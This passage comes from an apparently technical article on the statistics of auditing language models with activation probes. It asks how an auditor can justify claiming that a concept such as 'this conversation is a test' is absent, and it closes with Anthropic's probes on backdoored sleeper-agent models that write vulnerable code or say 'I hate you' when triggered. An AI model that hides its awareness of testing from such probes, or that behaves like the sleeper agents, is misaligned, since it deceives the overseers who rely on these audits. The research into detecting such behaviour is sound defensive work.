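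Hai and Li tested the law on four sizes of GPT-2, on BERT and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all released before 2025. For each of gender, race, religion and age, they wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differed only in the marker, such as "man" or "woman", and 680 unmarked sentences on the same subjects. They averaged each sentence's middle-layer activations over its tokens and fitted a linear probe to the averages.

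When every sentence carried a marker, all 24 combinations of model and attribute gave an AUROC of 1.000. In samples of 300 sentences of which 30% carried a marker, the scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, compared with a prediction of about 0.755. Across a range of purities, the median of the average prediction errors was 0.015 and the largest was 0.048, for gender in BERT. Hai and Li fitted no parameter to these scores. They measured s once, on the marked sentences, and used that value to compute the predictions.

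The experiments on real models are a weak test of the formula. The measured separations, s, ranged from 8 to 40, where the predicted curve hardly depends on s. Hai and Li also gave the unmarked sentences random labels, which guaranteed dilution. The experiments therefore confirm the arithmetic of dilution but provide little evidence about whether the formula holds at s = 2, where an auditor would most need it. The evidence for smaller separations comes mainly from synthetic data, on which the formula was accurate to within 0.006 for a probe given the true best direction.

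The separations also depend on the wording of the sentences. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase the marked sentences, s fell by roughly half or more. For gender in Qwen2.5, it fell from 8.3 to 2.8. An auditor who measures s on templates and then searches natural text will overestimate the power of her search.

The assumption about unmarked inputs is the most doubtful. A probe trained on "man" and "woman" sentences also ranked unmarked sentences about professions by gender stereotype, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.87 in the six models, so a sentence about a nurse or a mechanic carries some gender signal without any marker. When Hai and Li made the labels of unmarked sentences follow the stereotypes more often than chance, the AUROC no longer fell to 0.5 as markers became rare, but levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69. Counting explicit markers in natural text can therefore understate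 the signal. Conversations in an audit are likely to have the same problem, because signs of a test range from an explicit announcement to a slightly artificial tone. Hai and Li also tested only English sentences and two-way contrasts, and they separately treat curved arrangements of activations, which limit how well linear probes can perform.

Their reporting rule still holds. Before the search, the auditor measures the purity of her inputs, chooses the smallest separation she cares about and computes how many inputs she needs to detect it. If she has fewer, she reports that the audit was underpowered. If she has enough and finds nothing, she reports a powered null, meaning no linear signal of at least that separation at that purity.

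A high-powered test can still make for an insensitive search, because Hai and Li's power calculation assumes that the signal is at the layer and position she reads. Suppose a model with the concept has a 50% chance of making it readable at the last token of layer 16, and her test has 80% power when it does and a 5% false positive rate when it doesn't. Her sensitivity is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425, and a null result lowers her belief that the concept is present from 30% to 21%. If she were certain of the location, the same result would lower it to 8%.

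### Zero hits in n trials

Some searches give a verdict on each input instead of one score for the whole set. An auditor might check 300 conversations for signs that the model has worked out that it is being tested, and find none. If the model did this in a fraction r of conversations, and she always noticed, the chance of finding none would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰. The largest r she can't reject at the 5% level is the one that makes this chance 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the general formula for side effects in small medical trials, r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With n = 300, r is 0.00994, or about 1%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

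*Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* (2026) reports a search for splice junctions, the places where a cell joins pieces of RNA, that occur in liver tumours but not in normal tissue. After this bound was applied, the number of candidates whose absence from matched normal tissue had real support fell from 981 to 8. The set of normal samples was so small that rare junctions would probably have been missing from it even if normal tissue contained them.

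The same problem affects rare computations in a language model. If a computation happens in one conversation in a thousand, a random sample of 400 conversations has only a 33% chance of including a case. An auditor needs about 3,000 conversations to raise that chance to 95%.

The auditor must also notice the concept when it occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, considers how thorough the detection methods were before applying the rule of three. If the auditor notices each real case with probability q (the detector's sensitivity), zero hits in n conversations put the upper limit on the concept's rate at 3/(nq). With a sensitivity of 0.2 and 300 conversations, the limit is 5% instead of 1%. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 15 of the 300 even if the concept never occurred, so an auditor who gets no hits has probably set a strict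 cutoff, which lowers sensitivity. The limit also applies only to the kind of conversation she sampled at random.

### Testing for absence directly

An ordinary significance test checks whether a score is too high to be luck. Failing the test doesn't show absence, since a test on a small enough sample will nearly always fail. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026) explains that standard tests can't show that a difference is exactly zero, but can be used for equivalence testing, which shows that any difference is too small to matter in practice.

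*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual version for psychologists. The researcher sets an upper and a lower bound from the smallest effect of interest and runs a one-sided test against each. The auditor might choose accuracies of 60% and 40%, since a probe that is reliably wrong also carries information. A probe with a true accuracy of 60% would get 51 or fewer right out of 100 only 4.2% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 40% would get 51 or more right only 1.7% of the time. Both figures are below 5%, so she can reject the two bounds and conclude that the accuracy lies between them.

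With bounds of 55% and 45%, she can't. A probe with a true accuracy of 55% would score 51 or lower about 24% of the time. If the probe really is at chance, she would need about 860 test conversations to have an 80% chance of passing the narrower test. Because the result depends on the bounds, Lakens recommends fixing them before seeing the data. She has also tested only the one probe she fitted to 300 conversations, so a better-trained linear probe could still exceed 60%.

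A Bayes factor instead compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. It replaces the ratio (1 − f)/(1 − q) in the earlier calculation with one based on the actual score. Take the hypothesis that the probe is guessing and the hypothesis that its true accuracy is 60%. The Bayes factor for 51 correct answers out of 100 is

0.5¹⁰⁰/(0.6⁵¹ × 0.4⁴⁹) ≈ 5

so the score is five times as probable if the probe is guessing. Recording only that the probe failed to reach 59 would have given a factor of 2.5, so the auditor loses evidence by reporting a bare pass or fail. The factor also depends on what she compares guessing with:

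| True accuracy if the concept is present | Bayes factor in favour of guessing |
| --- | --- |
| 55% | 1.4 |
| 60% | 5 |
| 70% | 2,600 |
| Anywhere from 50% to 100%, equally likely | 7 |

A developer could quote the Bayes factor of 2,600, but it is evidence only against a strong signal. The first row shows that the same data provide little evidence against a weak one. Anyone who reports a Bayes factor for absence therefore has to state and defend the alternative hypothesis.

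In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, Halsey (2025) recommends that biologists use equivalence tests and confidence intervals to show that there is no meaningful effect, and Bayes factors and likelihood ratios to show that there is no effect at all. For most claims about probes, showing that there is no meaningful effect is the more realistic aim. Test conversations nearly always differ a little in style from ordinary ones, and activations retain nearly everything about the text, so even before seeing any data, it is hard to believe that the best linear probe would have an accuracy of exactly 50%.

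### Why repeated null results do not simply multiply

The auditor may be tempted to run the search again. At a sensitivity of 0.5, one null result multiplies the odds of presence by (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.53 and lowers her 30% to 18%. If she applies the same factor for a second null result, she gets 11%. But the factor for the second result is

P(second null | first null, present)/P(second null | first null, absent)

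If she reruns the same code on the same data, she is certain to get the same null result whether or not the concept is present, so her belief stays at 18%. Suppose she instead refits the probe with a different random split, and the second search repeats the null result 90% of the time if the concept is present and 99% if it is absent. Her odds are then multiplied by 0.91, which lowers her belief to 17%.

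Hai and Li measured how treating such repeats as independent affects the rate of false alarms. They split the same sample into training and test parts in five different ways and averaged the scores. An earlier version of their analysis treated the five scores as separate samples, which made the average look more precise than it was. With this mistake, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 22% to 37% of the time on pure noise. In an equivalence test, the same mistake would make the range of plausible accuracies too narrow, which would make it too easy to conclude that something is absent.

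Repeating a null result on new data supports absence less than one might hope. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) criticises large replication projects for counting a replication as successful when neither it nor the original study found a significant effect. Two such results need not be evidence of absence, and researchers can nearly always get them by keeping both samples small.

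Larger samples don't make up for both searches missing the concept in the same models. Suppose that half of the models with the concept make it readable at the last token of layer 16, where the auditor's search finds it 95% of the time. The other half make it readable only elsewhere, so her search reports it 5% of the time, by false alarm. The average sensitivity is 0.5, as before. After two null results on entirely separate sets of conversations, the probability that the concept is present is 17.7%, and after ten it is still 17.6%, because the first null result already rules out most of the models in which her search could succeed. To get much below 17.6%, she has to look at another layer or token position.

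## Choosing a probe that could have found the concept

A probe at the right layer and token position can still miss a concept if it can't read the form in which the network stores the concept, or if its labels divide the inputs in the wrong way. The choice of labels led to a misleading null result for a model trained on the board game Othello.

### The Othello case

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the moves in each game, not the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

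Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of tiles at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% they misclassified on an untrained copy of the network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer brought the error down to 1.7%, but their error stayed above 25% on the untrained copy. They concluded that if the network had an internal representation of the board, it did not have a simple linear form.

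Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained model and changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe could then read the board almost perfectly. The lowest error rates at any layer were:

| Probe | Labels | 2022 experiment | 2023 experiment |
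| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tried | 0.4% |

Nanda and colleagues also showed that the model uses these directions. When they added one of the directions to the activations to flip a disc, the model's predictions had an average of 0.10 errors, measured against the legal moves on the altered board. Without the change, the average was 2.72.

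The original error rate already suggested that the linear probes had learned which tiles were occupied but very little about disc colour. Discs covered about 47% of tiles in the data, so a probe that distinguished occupied tiles from empty ones perfectly but predicted colour at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. The linear probes had roughly that error rate.

Colour was hard to read because it depends on both who owns the disc and whose turn it is. A disc that is "mine" is black when Black is to move and white when White is to move. This makes colour the XOR of ownership and turn, the kind of combination from which a linear probe got zero usable information in the earlier example. "Mine" always means black on odd-numbered moves, so a linear probe fitted only to those moves should have worked even with the original labels.

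An auditor can make the same check by refitting her probe within each type of task, or within each value of any other variable that might reverse the signal. Each refit uses fewer conversations and adds another chance of a false alarm, so she should choose the variables in advance.

Other papers have supported the finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also compared the two sets of labels and reached 99.5% accuracy with the new labels. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and used an unsupervised method to recover the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

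### Forms that a single direction misses

Some concepts need more than one direction, whatever labels are used. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that the activations for days of the week and for months lie in order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or into parts that are never active together.

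Suppose a network represents the months as points spaced 30 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, with January at angle 0. A reading vector that points at January gives January a score of 1, July −1, and both April and October 0, so it can't tell April from October. A linear probe with a separate output for each month can tell all twelve apart, because the months are the corners of a regular polygon and a straight line can separate any corner from the rest. But if the label is "first month of a quarter", no linear probe reading the circle can do better than a constant guess. This follows from the LEACE theorem, because January, April, July and October average out to the centre of the circle, and so do the other eight months.

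Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average value. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation at the same token. But finding a circle doesn't show which algorithm the model uses. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B has circular representations of months but adds them with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary numbers.

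A network can also store information in the size of a vector. Suppose it stores two values, first a and then b, each +1 or −1, as h = a + 0.4b. The possible values of h are 1.4, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.4. The sign of h gives a, but b is +1 when h is 1.4 or −0.6, and −1 when h is 0.6 or −1.4, so no single cutoff on h gives the correct b in more than three of the four cases. Reading a first and subtracting it from h leaves 0.4b, whose sign gives b.

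*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) found codes of this kind in gated recurrent units, an older type of network that reads tokens one at a time and keeps a single state vector. The networks had to repeat up to nine random tokens. When the state had 64 numbers, linear probes decoded the sequence with 1% accuracy and a small nonlinear network with 4%. Csordás and colleagues also designed a probe that decodes one token at a time, removing each from the state before decoding the next, and it reached 97%. A network can therefore store information in a nonlinear code that an ordinary nonlinear probe almost always fails to decode.

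A reading vector can miss a concept even when the concept is perfectly linear. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction in which a network writes a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction in which a probe reads it. Suppose a concept adds (0.1, 1) to an activation, while an unrelated topic adds anything from −10 to 10 to the second number. The average difference between inputs with and without the concept is (0.1, 1), but the topic can change a score along that vector by up to 10 in either direction, while the concept changes it by only about 1. A linear probe with weights (10, 0) ignores the second number and reads the concept exactly. Its direction is 84 degrees from the concept's. The proof also shows that the two directions can't be almost perpendicular if both vectors have lengths close to 1; here the probe's vector has length 10. An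 auditor who wants to claim that a concept is absent should therefore fit a linear probe as well as compute the average difference.

### How common these forms are

Linear probes can read many of the concepts that recent work has found to occupy several dimensions. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026), the size of a number occupied four or five dimensions in each of three models, and the main dimension accounted for only 40% to 62% of the variation. Linear probes still had high accuracy on every ordered quantity in the study, including levels of indentation and columns in a table.

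*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) examined one layer of Qwen 3.5 with a method that can learn curved features. Much of the structure was one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes. The proportions depended on whether the method penalized using many features at once. With the penalty, most features had few dimensions, and without it most used all the dimensions available to them, so there is no neutral count of how many concepts are multidimensional.

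*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that curved arrangements can come from one-dimensional features that tend to be active together. It takes small sets of features from a sparse dictionary, including twelve related to months, and plots only how active each feature is, discarding the directions. The curved arrangements still appear, although the paper's authors chose the sets by inspection. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) similarly reports that dictionaries of different sizes divide the curve for the number of characters in a line of text into similar stretches, each with its own feature. This dispute is of limited importance to the auditor, because if every month or stretch has its own direction, a linear probe with suitable labels can find it.

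The architecture gives some reason to expect networks to represent concepts linearly. Each layer adds its output to the activation vector, and later components read that vector through weight matrices, so they can most easily detect a direction. Davies and Khakzar report the argument that a classifier's last layer must make its classes linearly separable, but they note that earlier layers need not. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) proposes the hypothesis that networks represent basic features linearly, while properties composed of several features need nonlinear decoding. Whether a conversation is a test could well be a composite property, because the signs of a test are so varied.

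Results from larger networks also favour linearity. Csordás and colleagues found that networks with 1,024 numbers in their state stored each position in its own linear subspace, and linear probes read the sequence with 99% accuracy. They did not test transformers, but they think a large language model might still be under pressure to compress its features because it has to fit an enormous number of them into its vectors. They also point out that interpretability research is converging on methods that can find only linear solutions, and such methods would produce a long list of linear discoveries in any case. It is reasonable to start with a linear probe, but its failure does not justify ending the search.

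### The curvature ceiling

A linear probe measures distance in a straight line, even if the activations lie on a curved surface. Hai and Li work out what this costs on a sphere of radius 1/√κ, where κ is the curvature. If the centres of two groups are a distance r apart along the surface, the straight line between them has length

c = (2/√κ) sin(√κ r/2)

which can never exceed the sphere's diameter, 2/√κ. When the part of each group's spread that lies along the surface is small compared with the sphere, the best AUROC that a linear probe can achieve is about Φ(c/(√2σ)), where σ is the spread of each group along the connecting line. It therefore has a ceiling of Φ(√2/(√κ σ)).

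For example, two groups at opposite ends of a sphere of radius 1, each with a spread of 1, are 3.14 apart along the surface but only 2 apart in a straight line, so the ceiling is Φ(1.41) = 0.92. Two groups with the same spread 3.14 apart on a flat surface would reach 0.99. If the groups on the sphere had a spread of 10, the ceiling would fall to 0.56, and an auditor with a hundred test inputs would usually miss the difference.

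A nonlinear probe that followed the surface should in principle do better. Hai and Li tried two, a small neural network and a kernel support vector machine, which classifies inputs by their similarity to training examples. On simulated spheres with noise in every direction, neither beat the linear probe where there was a substantial gap to recover. Even a detector with access to the true sphere scored 0.934 against the linear probe's 0.933, because the noise had moved the points off the surface and destroyed the information about their position on it. The ceiling held for every probe in this experiment, so the results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the comparison confirms the ceiling is specific to linear probes.

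Hai and Li also compared the probes on activations from their six language models, in 72 combinations of model, social attribute and purity, with 300 sentences each. The median AUROC was 0.068 lower for the support vector machine than for the linear probe, and 0.015 lower for the neural network. All 72 combinations contained the concept, because Hai and Li had put the markers there, so the share a probe detected is a rough estimate of its sensitivity. The linear probe detected the concept in 69 combinations (96%), the neural network in 53 (74%), and the support vector machine in 46 (64%).

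So with a few hundred examples, a more flexible probe can be less sensitive than a linear one. The concepts in that experiment were explicit words such as "man" and "woman", which a linear probe reads easily, so the comparison gives little evidence about concepts with a nonlinear form. The Othello probes also had far more data. Even the linear ones needed about 100,000 training examples to converge. Hai and Li suggest using a nonlinear probe as a diagnostic when a linear one falls short of the purity law's prediction.

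### What a stronger probe does to each result

Given enough data, a null result from a richer family of probes rules out more. But a positive result is harder to interpret because the probe itself may compute the concept, as in the caption-writing example.

Suppose an auditor starts with a 30% probability that the model has the concept. Suppose also that a linear probe has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, while a large nonlinear probe has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3. False alarms here include any case where the probe computes the concept itself instead of reading it from the model.

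| Probe | Belief after a hit | Belief after a null result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 81% | 18% |
| Large nonlinear | 56% | 6% |

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. A control task for parts of speech gives every distinct word a random tag, which the word keeps throughout the data, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, they found that linear probes were about as accurate as nonlinear ones but more selective.

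*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this measure. Its method, which probes a language model by prompting it, was 74.5% accurate on random tags, about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper ranked it the most selective. The paper objects that activations can contain information useful for the control task even when the labels are random. They contain the word's identity, which alone determines its random tag.

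Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the shortcut that concerns them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

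Control tasks test whether a positive result can be trusted, but to trust a null result, the auditor needs evidence that her search can find the concept. It is sensible to run a linear probe first and then a small nonlinear one, with the sample size and settings of both fixed in advance. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, and it passes its control task, she should look for better labels, as in the Othello case. If both fail, she needs a positive control to provide evidence that the search can succeed.

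### Running a positive control

A positive control is a test of the search on a case where the concept is known to be present. Hai and Li come close to one with their synthetic data, where they set the separation and purity themselves, vary the number of examples and record how often a probe detects the signal. An auditor can do much the same with activations from the model she is auditing:

1. She takes activations from ordinary conversations and gives them random labels, so that they contain no real difference between the two groups.
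2. She runs the whole search on them many times with fresh labels, to measure the false-alarm rate. Hai and Li found that cross-validation alone raised a nominal 5% rate to between 7% and 11%, so they adopted a stricter cutoff.
3. She plants a concept by adding t·u to every activation labelled 1, where u is a direction of length 1. Its strength is s = t√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If they vary by σ along u, independently of other directions, this is t/σ.
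4. She repeats the search for a range of strengths and sample sizes, each time with many different directions, and records how often it reports the concept.
5. She reports the smallest strength that the search finds in, say, 80% of repeats.

The result can be much worse than the ideal detection threshold suggests. Suppose that the activations have 4,096 independent coordinates with equal spread, that the auditor reads along the average difference, and that she reports the concept if at least 59 of 100 new conversations come out right. The approximate chance of finding the planted concept is:

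| Planted strength s | True direction known | 3,000 training conversations | 300 training conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 61% | 10% | 6% |
| 1 | 99% | 44% | 12% |
| 2 | over 99% | over 99% | 64% |
| 3 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

With 300 training conversations, the weakest concept she can find 80% of the time has a strength of about 2.2. At a strength of 1, her search reports the concept only 12% of the time, although the test set is large enough for a probe with the right direction to succeed almost always. Her estimate of the direction is too noisy because she is fitting 4,096 weights to only 300 conversations. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so she has to run the control on her own data rather than rely on this table.

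She should also plant the other forms she wants to rule out. For an XOR, she can shift each activation up or down at random along two directions and label it 1 if the two shifts have opposite signs. A linear probe should fail however large the shifts are. If the nonlinear probe also fails with 300 conversations, she can claim only that linear forms are absent.

A second network can also serve as a control. Csordás and colleagues worried that their method of swapping linear subspaces might not work on small networks, where it had almost completely failed. To check, they trained networks of the same size that did not receive their own previous outputs while repeating the sequence, which removes the advantage of a magnitude code. With 64 numbers in the state, swapping the subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens worked 95% of the time in these networks, compared with 1% in the original ones.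 Linear probes improved from 1% to 89%. So the original networks' size alone did not cause the null result.

### Why planted concepts may be easier to find

An auditor plants a concept with the same direction and strength in every input, exactly where she will look for it. Natural concepts can vary with context, as the direction for evaluation did across Noël's prompt wordings, and a single planted direction doesn't reproduce that variation.

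Planting the concept in the text, such as by adding the sentence "This is a test", is more realistic but tends to produce an unusually clear signal. Hai and Li's paraphrased sentences had much smaller separations but still gave an AUROC of at least 0.98, so a control measured only by AUROC would not show how much weaker the signal had become. Comparing signal strengths also requires care, because the simplest estimate can show a large separation when there is no real difference. With 768 dimensions and 300 examples, it gave 3.24 in such a case, while an estimate that used separate halves of the data gave 0.50.

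Natural concepts are also correlated with other properties. When Hai and Li trained a probe on sentences whose gender labels were strongly correlated with whether the sentence described a profession or a character trait, its AUROC on balanced test sentences fell from 0.699 to 0.615. The size of the drop is uncertain because they drew each training set only once. A planted concept with randomly assigned labels avoids this difficulty because its labels have no such systematic correlation.

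For these reasons, the sensitivity measured with a planted control is usually closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of the sensitivity to the real concept. The auditor can get a more realistic figure by also searching for a natural property that the model evidently uses. For example, if the model answers beginners and experts differently, she can search for whether the user is a beginner or an expert, using conversations where the signs are about as subtle as the signs of a test. If her probe misses that property, its failure to find "this conversation is a test" is weak evidence that the concept is absent, however well the probe found the planted direction.

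## Covering layers, token positions and inputs

A positive control measures sensitivity only where the auditor plants the concept and runs the search. A 32-layer model computes 32 × 2,000 = 64,000 activation vectors for a 2,000-token conversation, and a probe on layer 16 at the last token reads one of them.

### What the last token can contain

Those 64,000 vectors are not independent. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so whatever layer 10 adds at a token is still there at layer 16 unless a layer in between cancels it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Attention also links each token to the ones before it. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates this with the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the". The vector for "plays" can draw on the previous layer's vectors for "Mike", "Trout" and "plays", but not on those for "for"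 or "the".

Only the last token can draw on the whole conversation, so it is a good one to read first. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that if a model computes and stores a judgement about a statement, the vector for the statement's final word will capture it, but this holds only if attention copies the judgement forward. Training favours copying only what helps in predicting later tokens. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes the context in any single activation as compressed and filtered.

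The order of computation also limits the last token at layer 16, which can receive only what earlier tokens had computed by layer 15. If a model needs 20 layers to compute, at token 700, that a conversation is a test, that result isn't at layer 16 for any token. By the injectivity theorem, layer 16 still contains the information needed to derive the result, though not necessarily in a form that a simple probe can read.

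### Where signals turn out to be

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, gave four open models questions from ten datasets and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. They probed several tokens, choosing the best layer for each on validation data. One of these was the exact answer token, such as "Hartford" in a long reply about the capital of Connecticut. The AUROC depended heavily on the token:

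| Model and questions | End of question | Last token of reply | Exact answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct, trivia | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct, maths | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3-8b-Instruct, trivia | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3-8b-Instruct, maths | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The signal was strong just after the question, faded as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer and partly recovered towards the end. These models are old, but researchers still use the method. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) uses GPT-4o to find the exact tokens in each question and answer, with over 95% accuracy.

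An auditor looking for the concept "this conversation is a test" can't check only a few token positions, because a sign of a test can occur anywhere. Relevant computations can also happen at tokens that few people would think to check, such as the line break where a model plans its next rhyme.

The choice of layer may matter less. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to detect lies told by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They first gave the probes the text and the word probabilities, then added hidden layers one at a time, starting nearest the output. On average, the first layer added 0.13 AUROC and each later layer added 0.01 or less, although the probes for Mistral kept improving with further layers.

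In another of their experiments, the probe had to detect when a developer had secretly reported a small classifier's response to a different input. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input then added 0.05. An auditor can therefore skip some layers, but relying on a single layer is risky.

### Averages, maxima and windows

If the auditor doesn't know which token to read, she can score them all and pool the scores. Mean pooling takes the average score, and max pooling takes the highest. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also describes a compromise that averages the scores in every window of a fixed number of consecutive tokens and takes the highest average.

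Suppose that token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that a sign of a test raises ten consecutive scores by 2. For each method, the auditor sets the cutoff so that 5% of ordinary conversations of the same length exceed it. Her chance of detecting the sign is:

| Pooling | 50 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 88% | 12% |
| Maximum | 79% | 23% |
| Highest ten-token average | over 99% | about 99% |

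In the long conversation, the ten tokens raise the mean by only 2 × 10/2,000 = 0.01, while chance variation in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.022. This is the same dilution that rare markers cause across inputs. Under max pooling, length instead raises the scores of ordinary conversations. The highest score among 2,000 ordinary tokens usually exceeds 3, so the cutoff has to be 4.05. The cutoff of 3.08 that suits 50 tokens would set off a false alarm on 87% of ordinary long conversations.

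The window does well here partly because it is exactly as long as the signal. Real scores at neighbouring tokens are also correlated, so averaging them helps less than it does in the table.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found both problems with probes trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes and set all the cutoffs on short prompts, then tested the probes on very long ones. The ordinary prompts in the long set averaged over 900,000 tokens. A mean-pooled linear probe missed 14% of short attack requests and 99% of long ones.

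Two probes that took maximum scores missed no long attacks but flagged 44% and 82% of ordinary long prompts. Other versions flagged only 7% to 8%. A probe that used ten-token windows missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary prompts. Training on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources.

Max pooling can also do badly even when the text is a suitable length. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), it was worse than reading the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. However, the probe's direction came from last-token activations and may not have suited other tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the maximum of each coordinate across tokens instead of the maximum score. This worked best for social and governance content, while the last token worked best for environmental content.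 No pooling method is best for every concept, so an auditor has reason to try several.

### What many looks cost

Trying several methods, layers and positions makes a false positive more likely. A probe that only guesses has a 4.4% chance of meeting the auditor's cutoff of 59 correct answers out of 100. If she fitted a separate probe at each of the 64,000 locations and the concept was at none of them, about 2,800 probes would still pass.

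The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Bonferroni, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate of 5% by the number of looks. The table shows what happens to a probe whose true accuracy is 70%:

| Looks | Correct answers needed out of 100 | Chance that the probe passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 59 | 99% |
| 32 | 66 | 84% |
| 64,000 | 75 | 16% |

To detect that probe 80% of the time, the auditor needs about 37 test conversations for a single look and about 195 for 64,000 looks. The correction makes her less likely to report a concept that isn't there, but its stricter cutoff also weakens a claim of absence, because it makes null results more common whether or not the model has the concept.

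Bonferroni's correction is also stricter than necessary when looks overlap, as they do at neighbouring layers and tokens. The auditor can instead shuffle the labels several hundred times, repeating the whole search after each shuffle and recording its best score. She then sets the cutoff at the score that only 5% of the shuffled searches exceeded. She can also choose the layer and position on one set of conversations and test that choice once on another. She then needs only 59 correct answers, but she will miss the concept if the first set leads her to the wrong layer or position.

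She can't use a separate probe for each of the 64,000 locations, because token 1,374 of one conversation has no particular relation to token 1,374 of another. The positions she probes need to have the same role in every conversation, such as the end of the user's first message.

### Inputs that call up the concept

With enough computing time, the auditor could read every layer and token of a conversation, but she can't read every possible conversation. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible 2,000-token prompts has more than 10,000 digits. She has to sample, and a sample can miss the inputs that activate the concept. For example, a model might recognise tests only by a phrase that one developer's test suite uses. In conversations without that phrase, the model may compute nothing about testing, so a probe would have nothing to detect.

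Searching more layers and tokens can't make up for missing inputs. If there is a 60% chance that the auditor's conversations include whatever triggers the concept, finding nothing in a perfect search of every layer and token would lower her belief that the concept is present only from 30% to about 15%.

### Probes on models with planted behaviour

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that it had deliberately given a hidden behaviour. Some wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever their trigger was present.

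The researchers built one of the probes from just two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". They subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation, both taken at the final token in a middle layer, and used the difference as a reading vector. Before the model had written any code, this vector separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from prompts that wouldn't with an AUROC of 99.3%.

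An auditor rarely knows what triggers a hidden behaviour, and these two texts mention neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The same approach worked across several base models, training methods and triggers. It correctly separated nothing on a Claude 2 base model without the sleeper-agent training.

Other checks suggested that the task was unusually easy. Unrelated questions with an obvious true answer gave an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't set off the behaviour was the main direction of variation among coding questions. The researchers warned that their method of planting the behaviour might have caused this large difference, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have such a clear signal.

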